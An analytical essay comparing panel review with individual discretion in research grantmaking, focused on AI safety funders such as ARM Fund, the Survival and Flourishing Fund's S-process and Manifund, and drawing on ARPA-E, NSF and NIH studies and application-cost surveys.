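Some funds still have one person investigate each application but add a vote. At ARM Fund, which pays for work to reduce AI risk, the investigating fund manager writes up the application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers read the write-up and may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3, according to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*.

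The scale includes negative scores because a grant can do harm. The fund's managers worry about work that speeds up AI development or makes dangerous AI look safe.

The fund also says it wants to bet on projects that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal. Averaging the scores works against this. If the investigator gives a proposal 5 and two colleagues give it 1, the average is 2.3 and the fund rejects it, while a proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 3 averages 3.3 and is approved. The scores also aren't fully independent, because the colleagues read the investigator's assessment before giving theirs.

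### The S-process as an algorithm

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an algorithm designed to favour projects that at least one person is excited about. It calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process". The basic steps, as Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described them, are these:

1. Each recommender states how much the next dollar to each applicant would be worth. The value normally falls as the applicant gets more money.
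2. The program lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, it allocates some money to the applicant that this recommender values most at that point.
3. The recommenders look at the results, vote on which applicants to discuss, and change their numbers. The program runs again after each change, until the last meeting.
4. The donor states in a similar way how much it is worth to defer to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts.

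Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $400,000 to distribute in slices of $100,000. The donor trusts Ana and Ben equally. The applicants are the hidden-abilities team, a training course and a theory group. Each cell shows the value of the first, second and third slice.

| | Hidden-abilities team | Training course | Theory group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 3 | 6, 5, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 5, 4 | 10, 8, 2 |
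| Average | 5, 4, 1.5 | 6, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 1 |
| **Result of taking turns** | **$200,000** | **$0** | **$200,000** |
| **Result of averaging** | **$100,000** | **$200,000** | **$100,000** |

Ana goes first and gives a slice of the money to the hidden-abilities team, a grant she values at 10. Ben gives one to the theory group. On their second turns, each values another slice for their favourite at 8 and a slice for the course at 6, so each picks the favourite again. The money runs out before the course gets anything, although it is the only applicant that both of them like.

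With averaging, the program funds the slices with the highest numbers in the third row, which are the course's first slice at 6 and then three slices at 5.

With a budget of $600,000, taking turns would also fund the course. Ana would give it her third slice, which she would value at 6. Ben would then value a second slice for the course at 5, because it already had $100,000, and would still prefer that to a third slice for the theory group, which he would value at 2. The course and each of the others would end up with $200,000.

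Taking turns can leave both recommenders worse off by their own numbers. With $400,000, Ana values the result of taking turns at 18 (10 + 8) and the result of averaging at 21 (10 + 6 + 5), and the same is true for Ben. When they take turns, each spends on a favourite and hopes the other will pay for the course. Discussion can fix this if they notice the problem and change their numbers.

The advantage of taking turns depends on whether Ana knows something that Ben doesn't. If her 10 comes from having watched the team work, averaging it with his zero discards that knowledge. If it is a mistake, averaging limits the damage. The algorithm treats both cases the same way, and Wang's study of rejected conference papers gives little reason to assume that a lone enthusiast is usually right. Someone who thinks a project is harmful also has limited power to stop it. In the 2023 round, recommenders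 could publicly disown a grant, though none did.

### How the process distributed $34 million

In 2025, twelve recommenders used the S-process to advise Jaan Tallinn, the investor who supplied the money. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), they recommended $34.33 million in total, well above the expected $10 million to $20 million. The round had a general track and two specialised ones. The Freedom Track covered ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track covered ways to use AI to help people with little power.

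| Source of recommendation | Recommenders | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Simulated average recommender | None | Not stated | $3.58 million |

That is about $4.7 million for each Freedom recommender, $2.5 million for each Main recommender and $0.6 million for each Fairness recommender. The algorithm treats recommenders equally only if the donor does, and Tallinn's own numbers probably account for much of the difference. A group whose members have such unequal influence is quite different from a panel.

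The last row of the table comes from an imaginary recommender that the fund created, with values that were the average of everyone else's. Letting it allocate money too reintroduced averaging. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to the research organisation FAR.AI. In the example, an imaginary third recommender of this kind would have funded the training course.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, shows the opposite pattern. Of the $1.6 million recommended for it, $1.56 million came from the Freedom Track and nothing came from the simulated average. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were recommenders on the Main Track, which contributed only $46,000. There is therefore no sign that they used their position to fund MIRI, but readers of the results have to work this out from the table of grants.

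The donor makes the final decision. In 2023, the S-process recommended $223,000 for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also shares its advice with other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations for funding beyond what Tallinn was providing.

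The full process takes six to eight months. For faster payment, speculators chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers can approve a smaller "speculation grant", which usually arrives within a month of approval. By the time of the 2025 announcement, $6.15 million of the recommended money had already gone out this way.

Speculators also largely decide which applications reach the recommenders. Over 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026). As with the British research sponsors, an insider makes a quick decision before the more elaborate procedure begins. The fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, and expected to announce its main recommendations in September.

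### Should grantmakers write down their criteria?

In 2025, the head of a Washington advocacy group published a long series of online essays criticising how AI safety funders choose grants. Several of these funders had turned his group down, and it had closed, so he had a personal stake. His examples mainly concern AI governance (laws and policy), so his criticisms may not all apply to technical research.

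He argued that major funders had no formal procedure linking their decisions to their stated goals. The rejection letters he received from Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, contained no scores and no explanation of how the funder had weighed different considerations. He also looked up the staff of five funders and found nobody working on AI safety grants who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies many of the field's staff. He relied on LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, so he may have missed someone.

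He thought experience inside the movement was a poor substitute because grantmakers get so little feedback. A malaria funder can check whether malaria has fallen, but a funder that pays for a paper on AI policy may never find out whether the paper reduced the risk of catastrophe. It can therefore repeat the same mistake for years.

His remedy comes from his previous work on grants for homelessness services. Funders would publish a rubric that gives a set number of points for each achievement, score every application against it, and give written reasons whenever they ignored the result. He estimated that about half a per cent of a large funder's grant budget would pay for at least a couple of full-time staff to do this.

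Several grantmakers gave the critic reasons to doubt formal criteria. One feared that a rubric would lead applicants to chase points, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic replied that a rubric could also score the quality of the meetings. Another grantmaker had once favoured estimating how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too difficult and qualitative judgement was the best available method. A third doubted that any well-functioning fund had formalised criteria, but the critic could list several that publish them.

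Rubrics probably help less in research than in services for homeless people, because the future importance of a new theory of deception in language models can't be counted like beds in a shelter. A rubric could also make scores more consistent merely by rewarding whatever is easiest to see, such as a track record. Hesselberg and colleagues expected only small gains from clearer criteria.

The critic has a stronger case about openness. If a funder gives too many points for meetings, outsiders can see that and object, but they can't argue with a grantmaker's hunch. The charge of secrecy applies less to the technical call, because Open Philanthropy published eligibility criteria and suggested projects for each research area. Applicants still couldn't know how it would weigh a risky idea against a weak budget.

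A funder could test the rubric with little effort by having two grantmakers each judge the same 30 old applications, first in their usual way and then with the rubric, without conferring. If the rubric didn't make them agree more often, it would only have added paperwork.

### Three jobs in one application

Another proposal would split up the work of applying. Applicants now have to identify what the field lacks, design a project to supply it, and show that they are the right person to run it. Someone excellent at one of these may be poor at the others. A grantmaker who rejects an application might therefore be turning down a good idea because the applicant is unsuited to run it, or a good researcher because the proposed project is weak.

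The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, already separates some of these jobs. It invites ideas for projects that would prepare the world for advanced AI, including from people who don't want to run them. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, then helps find funders and a leader. Atlas Computing wants to employ people full-time to find neglected problems and define projects to solve them. A grantmaker would then only have to decide whether a particular person could carry out a particular plan.

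Manifund gives its regrantors nearly the opposite advice, to fund people rather than projects. The two views probably suit different work. A dataset or incident registry needs a clear specification and a competent manager, and who thought of it may not matter much. Research usually changes direction after the first surprising result, and a hired leader who doesn't fully understand the reasons behind someone else's design may not know what to change.

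Splitting the jobs also moves discretion to an earlier stage, because whoever decides which gaps matter will shape everything that follows. The sentence in NSF's call that excluded research on adversaries had this effect. It would make sense for several people to choose the gaps independently.

### Speed, responsibility and scarce staff

Defenders of discretionary grantmaking point out that some opportunities disappear while a funder deliberates. In October 2023, Becker, the regrantor, paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, a specialist in AI consciousness who might otherwise have spent that time applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Even at $250 each, three external reviews would have cost a tenth of the grant, and Long might have taken a job before the reviews arrived. The argument is much weaker for grants of several million dollars,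 because waiting a few weeks for those rarely changes much.

They also argue that a few exceptional successes produce most of the benefit, so a funder should accept many failures. ARM Fund compares itself to a venture capital firm in this respect. But an investor eventually learns which companies made money, whereas in AI safety it may take many years to tell whether a grantmaker with a string of disappointing projects was bold and unlucky or had poor judgement.

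Personal responsibility is a more distinctive advantage. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker wrote that having a budget made him examine his reasoning more closely than when he gave away his own money. He felt responsible for whether projects happened and didn't want to look foolish in front of his professional peers. A panel member whose score is averaged with others has less reason to feel either. But fear of embarrassment can also make people cautious, and a regrantor who backs a respected organisation is unlikely to look foolish.

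The strongest practical argument for letting individuals decide may be the shortage of staff. Perhaps a few dozen people worldwide evaluate AI safety grants, so requiring more of them to review each grant would mean fewer or slower grants. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows a few opportunities that nobody else has noticed. This is plausible for small grants within someone's own circle, but less so as budgets grow and regrantors run out of people they know well.

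Manifund's plan for finding more regrantors raises a conflict of interest. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies. Some of these employees are becoming wealthy, and Manifund wants such people to pay for part of their own regranting budgets in 2026. They know the technology and can judge a proposal quickly, but an employee with shares in a company could decide alone whether to fund research into the dangers of that company's products. Public explanations make the tie easier to notice, but as the Hendrycks grant showed, Manifund does not require a regrantor with a conflict to step aside.

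## What comparisons of panels and discretionary decisions show

Studying one agency that used both panels and lone grantmakers is a more useful way to learn which method chooses better than comparing two funders, which also differ in budget, subject and applicants. Researchers have done this at three American agencies, which fund energy technology, general science and medicine. No one appears to have published a similar study of an AI safety funder.

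### Directors who overruled the scores

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds energy technology that may well fail. It hires scientists and engineers as programme directors for three-year terms, and the law lets them recommend projects at their discretion instead of strictly following reviewers' scores (National Academies, *An Assessment of ARPA-E*, 2017). It still sends every full proposal to external reviewers, usually two to four, who score it from 1 to 5. The directors' choices can therefore be compared with what a simple ranking by score would have funded.

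Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared reviewers' scores with programme directors' choices for 1,216 proposals submitted to ARPA-E between 2009 and 2015, of which the agency selected 31 per cent. In a programme on car batteries, for example, the director chose 9 of 74 proposals, so Goldstein and Kearney drew an imaginary funding line under the nine with the best average scores. They called a project "promoted" if the director had funded it from below the line.

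Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent were promoted, compared with the roughly 69 per cent expected if directors had ignored the scores completely. Much of this disagreement between directors and reviewers could be ordinary noise in the scores, because a second panel would also have disagreed with the first. If single reviews have a reliability of 0.3, as in the imaginary call, and each proposal gets three reviews, about 44 per cent of a second panel's choices would fall below the first panel's line.

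When two proposals had the same average score, the directors tended to choose the one on which reviewers disagreed more, particularly if at least one reviewer had rated it very highly. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative". This result is less certain, because Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words and only 2 per cent of reviews used "creative".

Promoted projects did about as well as the others. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had led to a publication, a patent application or commercial progress, such as private investment. Promoted projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication and 3.1 points more likely to make commercial progress, but neither difference was statistically significant. The margin of error on the publication figure is about 15 points, so the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference.

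Projects whose lowest score fell below the equivalent line were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, so the harshest reviewer may sometimes have seen a real problem. But this was one of 15 comparisons, and one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

The directors also later managed the projects they chose, so they might have worked harder to rescue doubtful ones. They had read the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies before deciding, so the study tests discretion informed by about three outside reviews. It provides much less evidence about grantmakers who decide without any.

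### Small grants with no outside review

Between 1990 and 2006, NSF let its programme officers award Small Grants for Exploratory Research without external review. A researcher usually discussed an idea with an officer, then wrote a proposal of a few pages requesting up to $200,000, a limit NSF later raised. NSF made 4,972 of these grants, totalling $284 million.

NSF commissioned an evaluation from SRI International, a non-profit research company. Wagner and Alexander, who led it, linked more than 10 per cent of the grants to transformative results (*Evaluating transformative research programmes*, 2013). One grant supported early work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny pore. Another went to a researcher who suspected that gene activity in honeybees' brains affected their behaviour. He had held off submitting a full proposal because geneticists didn't consider honeybees suitable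 to study.

Wagner and Alexander had no control group, so their figure of 10 per cent does not show that these grants produced transformative results more often than grants chosen by panels. It is higher than the 3 per cent that the National Academies had suggested one might expect from research projects, but that was only an expectation. Wagner and Alexander found their cases partly by asking grantees and programme officers which projects were transformative, then checked citations and other records. Nobody had counted transformative results among NSF's ordinary grants in the same way, and the panels' grants might have done just as well.

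About two-thirds of the grantees who answered the survey had used their results, or planned to use them, in an ordinary proposal to a funder. Of those known to have submitted one, 73 per cent had been funded, 18 per cent had been rejected, and the rest were still waiting. A small grant may therefore give a later panel evidence to judge rather than only an idea, although researchers whose experiments failed probably didn't apply.

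Wagner and Alexander thought the high success rate showed that officers were still avoiding risk. That is possible, but they acknowledged that many failures would have raised doubts about the officers' judgement, so this kind of programme can be criticised for either result. NSF's spending is better evidence of caution. Officers could commit up to 5 per cent of funds to these grants, but a 2001 review found they were using about 0.6 per cent.

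ARPA-E's directors used their freedom much more, possibly because of their terms of employment. They leave after a few years and, as Goldstein and Kearney point out, gain little from a record of safe choices. Wagner and Alexander suspected that NSF did not reward its officers for taking risks. A funder that wants bold choices probably has to change how it treats staff whose projects fail, as well as letting them choose.

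### A case where reviewers did better

A 2020 study of NIH fellowships for early-career researchers, by Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness, was less favourable to discretion. NIH's panels score the applicants, but its institutes don't have to make awards in score order. According to *Peer review process best method to determine scientific funding, study finds* (2020), they found that peer review predicted high-quality research and a later independent career better than programme officers' discretion did.

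The staff may not have been trying to predict careers. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a later paper on NIH fellowships, reports that each institute considers its current research priorities when it offers fellowships. An institute that passes over a high scorer to support work on a neglected disease may get what it wanted, even if the fellow it chooses has a less distinguished career. The 2020 result is therefore stronger evidence against letting staff overrule a panel to find the best people than against letting them do so to pursue a mission.

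Panels should also do relatively well at awarding fellowships. In the experiment by Forscher and colleagues, NIH reviewers agreed more about the lead researcher than about anything else in an application. Choosing which AI safety PhD students to support is closer to judging a lead researcher than choosing between two untested research ideas is.

### The projects nobody got to see

Goldstein and Kearney could compare promoted projects only with other funded projects. They had no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down to make room for the promoted ones, and those results are needed to judge the directors' choices.

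A director with twenty grants to make might fund ten of the twenty top-scoring proposals and replace the other ten with lower-scoring ones. If half the projects in each funded group succeed, the two groups look equally good. But the published figures would be the same whether her replacements helped or hurt the programme, because they don't show how the ten dropped proposals would have done. If eight of those would have succeeded, the programme had three fewer successes than it would have had by following the scores, and if only two would have, it had three more.

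One way around this is to follow people instead of projects, because rejected applicants can still publish research. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2007) studied all applications to two kinds of NIH award over two decades, including unsuccessful ones, and looked at applicants' later publications and citations. They partly relied on comparing applicants just above and just below a funding line, who should be of nearly equal quality.

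That method is hard to apply to the funders covered here because it works best when the score determines who gets the money. When staff choose applicants from both sides of the line, the people funded and not funded may differ in ways the score doesn't record. The paper on NIH fellowships warns that, for this reason, the usual version of the method isn't suitable for evaluating those fellowships.

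Rejection can also change what applicants do next. Thijs Bol and colleagues compared Dutch early-career applicants above and below a funding cutoff, and The Scientist's *Study* reports that the rejected applicants later applied for fewer other grants. If a rejected AI safety researcher leaves for a job in industry, an evaluator who counts their papers five years later will partly be measuring the effect of the rejection.

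A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has suggested that NIH randomise which panels use golden tickets, and that NSF compare fast grants with standard review. An AI safety funder could have a panel and a grantmaker judge the same applications separately, fund the proposals that both wanted, and draw lots among those that only one wanted, since only the proposals they disagreed on can help show which method is better.

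If half of the grantmaker's picks in such a trial succeeded and 30 per cent of the panel's did, the funder would need about 90 disputed projects chosen by each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project made 60 awards in total, so several funders would have to pool their results, or one would have to run the trial for years.

A cheaper option in the meantime is for a funder to look up its rejected applicants after two years and read what they produced. Safety researchers often carry out rejected projects anyway, with other money or in their spare time, and publish the results online. The search would miss projects abandoned for lack of money, but it would show whether the funder had turned down work it now wished it had supported.

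### What applying and reviewing cost

Applicants do most of the work that competitive funding requires. The most recent estimate comes from *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two British research councils. Lead researchers typically spent 25 working days on the initial application, and each co-investigator spent six. Reviewers typically spent five hours on a proposal, and panel members spent about 33 hours preparing for a meeting.

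They valued all this time at £24,445 per application, of which applicants' time made up 89 per cent, reviewers' 7 per cent and panel members' 4 per cent. So a funder that abolished both external review and the panel would save at most about £2,700 per application, before the cost of having someone else judge the applications. The figures leave out the funder's running costs. Only 11 per cent of those surveyed responded, and people with strong feelings about paperwork may have been more likely to respond.

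Application costs are higher relative to the money awarded when fewer applications succeed. In the British schemes, an application cost about 3 per cent of the money it requested. Because 23 per cent of applications succeeded, the total cost of applying was 13 per cent of the money awarded. If only 7.5 per cent had succeeded, roughly the Alignment Project's rate, it would have been 38 per cent.

Other surveys also found that applications take weeks. In Australia in 2012, researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each medical research proposal. American astronomers and psychologists reported 116 hours for the lead researcher and 55 for co-investigators. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015), which surveyed them, found no link between time spent and success. But in about 70 per cent of their answers, the British applicants said that applying had at least some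 benefit, such as finding collaborators or sharpening an idea.

Shorter proposals save applicants time, but low success rates can offset much of the saving. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian health research centre where applicants spent about seven days on each short proposal, a fifth of the time an ordinary Australian grant application took. The centre funded only 21 of 304 applications over four rounds, so applicants collectively spent around 100 days for every grant awarded, compared with about 170 days for ordinary Australian grants. The centre's grants were also much smaller than a typical research grant.

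Simplifying a form may not reduce applicants' work if they spend the time they save on polishing. *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that researchers spent 614 working years on applications in 2014, up from 574 in 2012, after Australia's medical research council cut the number of fields in its online form. A strict word limit would probably reduce the work more reliably.

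The table compares the hours involved in two versions of a hypothetical AI safety call with 800 short applications and 100 invited full proposals. External reviewers and a panel choose the projects in one version, while a grantmaker recommends projects to a senior colleague in the other.

| Task | Assumption | Panel (hours) | Grantmaker (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 800 short applications | 7 days of 7.5 hours each | 42,000 | 42,000 |
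| Writing 100 full proposals | 171 hours each | 17,100 | 17,100 |
| Judging short applications | Three reviewers or one grantmaker, 1 hour each | 2,400 | 800 |
| Judging full proposals | Three reviewers at 5 hours each, or one grantmaker at 15 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Final decision | 12 panellists at 48 hours each, or 2 hours of a senior colleague's time per proposal | 576 | 200 |
| **Total** | | **63,576** | **61,600** |

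The seven days come from the Australian short proposals, the 171 hours from the American survey, and the reviewers' five hours from the British one. The panellists' 48 hours are the British figure of 33 hours for preparation plus an assumed two-day meeting. The other figures are guesses, including the number of full proposals and all of the grantmaker's hours. The table also leaves out the staff who recruit reviewers and organise the panel, so it somewhat understates the hours a panel requires.

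Even so, the two totals differ by only 3 per cent. If the short application took two days instead of seven, applicants would save 30,000 hours, about 15 times what the funder would save by dropping the panel. People who want to reduce the time grantmaking takes should therefore consider the length of the application before the choice of reviewers.

Reviewers' hours and grantmakers' hours aren't equally scarce, though. The panel process needs about 4,500 hours from qualified reviewers, while the discretionary process needs 2,500 from professional grantmakers, of whom there may be only a few dozen in AI safety. A funder should choose the process it can find people for.

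Programme officers with discretion can also save applicants time by discouraging hopeless proposals before anyone writes them. In 2005, NSF funded 76 per cent of the proposals for its small exploratory grants, more than three times its rate for reviewed proposals, because officers had usually discussed the idea with the applicant first. Researchers wrote about 1.3 proposals per exploratory grant, compared with more than four per reviewed award. But researchers who don't know to call the programme officer, or feel awkward about it, may never apply.

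### Promised and actual speed

AI safety funders publish their target decision times much more often than their actual ones. Most public dates show when a funder announced its awards, which may be long after applicants learned the outcome.

| Funder | Who chooses | Promised or usual time | What public dates show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Staff, then expert reviewers and a board | 8 to 10 weeks from the first deadline | Awards announced after about five months |
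| Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Staff and external reviewers | "By summer", after a May deadline | No awards announced by early October |
| Coefficient Giving, technical call, 2025 | Grantmaker and senior staff | About ten weeks, plus writing time | No decision times published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | Recommenders and donor | Six to eight months | Some money goes out earlier as speculation grants |
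| Manifund | One regrantor | Payment possible in under a week | No record of how long regrantors take to decide |

On the promises alone, only the regrantors are clearly faster than the panels, and they mostly make small grants.

The Australian health centre shortlisted applicants, interviewed some of them, and told everyone the result six to eight weeks after they applied. A process with outside review and interviews can therefore finish faster than Coefficient Giving promised in its call. However, the centre had fewer than 90 eligible applications per round, and handling 800 would be harder.

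Discretionary decisions have the clearest advantage when the chance to do the research would be lost by waiting. NSF used its small grants to get researchers into the field after Hurricane Katrina and the attacks of 11 September 2001, before the evidence disappeared. An AI safety funder might face a similar situation if a model behaved strangely and its developer planned to withdraw it in a month, since a call for proposals with a deadline, a shortlist and a meeting would take too long.

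### Who can find out what, and object

For a rejected applicant, the feedback matters more than whether a panel met. NSF sends applicants their reviews and lets them ask for reconsideration, but the Alignment Project gave most rejected applicants no individual feedback. Grantmakers who decide without a panel can tell applicants just as little, as the head of the Washington advocacy group found.

ARPA-E lets applicants answer the reviewers before the director decides, which is unusual. This seems more useful than an appeal, because the money is still available and the director can correct a misunderstanding without admitting a mistake. It would suit AI safety, where a reviewer from another field may misread the purpose of an experiment. British applicants in Pollitt and colleagues' survey complained about having a week or two to respond, which suggests that funders should give people enough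 time.

Most public funders publish their criteria and awards, but usually not the scores. With a panel, it can also be hard to tell who is responsible for a bad grant, because the reviewers are anonymous and only gave advice, while the officials can say they listened to the experts. It is easier to hold a programme director at ARPA-E responsible, because one person designed the programme and recommended the projects.

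Donors have more power than either group, since they can stop giving. Someone who funds a Manifund regrantor can often read the regrantor's reasons for each grant and choose a different one the next year. A donor to a pooled fund with unnamed evaluators has much less information for judging them. Named individuals with a public record can therefore be more accountable to donors than a panel is, though this doesn't help an applicant whom every regrantor ignores.

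Keeping records lets others check decisions made by either method. Goldstein and Kearney could check the directors' choices only because ARPA-E had kept reviewers' scores for every full proposal, including rejected ones. Nobody can do the same check if a grantmaker never asks outsiders for an opinion or a panel keeps only its final ranking.

### From batteries and medicine to AI safety

The main difference between AI safety and energy research is that funders find it harder to recognise success in AI safety. ARPA-E's battery programme aimed for a cost of $250 per kilowatt-hour when batteries cost $800 to $1,200. A director could choose an unusual design and find out within a few years whether it was getting closer to that target. AI safety has no agreed measure of how close researchers are to keeping a highly capable AI system under control, and this lack of feedback affects panels as much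 as grantmakers.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that ARPA-style discretion suits mission-oriented research on early-stage technologies in areas where the existing innovation system works poorly. Much of AI safety seems to fit, because it has a mission, its methods are young, and companies have limited reason to pay for research that mostly benefits others. But their argument depends on the funder being able to hire directors who know the technology well and will leave after a few years. In a field this small, a departing director may go straight to an organisation the programme funded.

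The speed of AI development strengthens the case for quick decisions on some projects. A study of how one current model behaves may lose much of its value when the developer replaces that model, so a five-month wait could take up much of the time in which the study would be useful. A proof about what any oversight method can achieve doesn't go out of date in the same way. A funder could reasonably send the study to a grantmaker and the proof to a panel.

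Ginther, however, said that peer review is even more necessary in medicine because some findings "could be a matter of life and death". AI safety researchers might say the same about a flawed test that convinces a company its model is safe. Checking the results before anyone relies on them would prevent more of this harm than a stricter grant panel, because grant reviewers see only a plan and the flaw may appear when the team carries it out.

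### Where each method has the better case

None of the studies compared panels with discretionary decisions on AI safety grants, so any advice to a safety funder is inferred from other kinds of grants. The inference is strongest for small, exploratory grants, because NSF's record with them is encouraging and a failure costs little. For a $50,000 first experiment, one informed person should be able to decide after a conversation, provided someone else handles applications from that person's friends and colleagues.

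The NIH result supports following the panel's scores for fellowships and other awards to individuals, unless the funder has a stated reason to depart from them. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI safety, because a panel may recognise conventional promise more easily than the ability to open up a new area of research.

For larger research programmes, it is harder to say whether a panel or a single director should choose the projects. A director is probably better placed to choose if the projects have to fit together, as in ARIA's programme on safe AI. A panel looks more attractive when the projects are independent, the funder lacks expertise in several of the subjects, a bad project could do real damage, or the money is public and a rejected applicant deserves reasons.

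For grants of around a million dollars, ARPA-E's arrangement may be the best one to copy. The funder would pay for two or three outside reviews, let applicants reply, and have a named person make the decision and explain in writing any departure from the scores. The reviews would cost little compared with the grant. The funder would also keep the scores of rejected proposals, so that after a few years it could check what became of those its grantmaker rejected despite favorable reviews.
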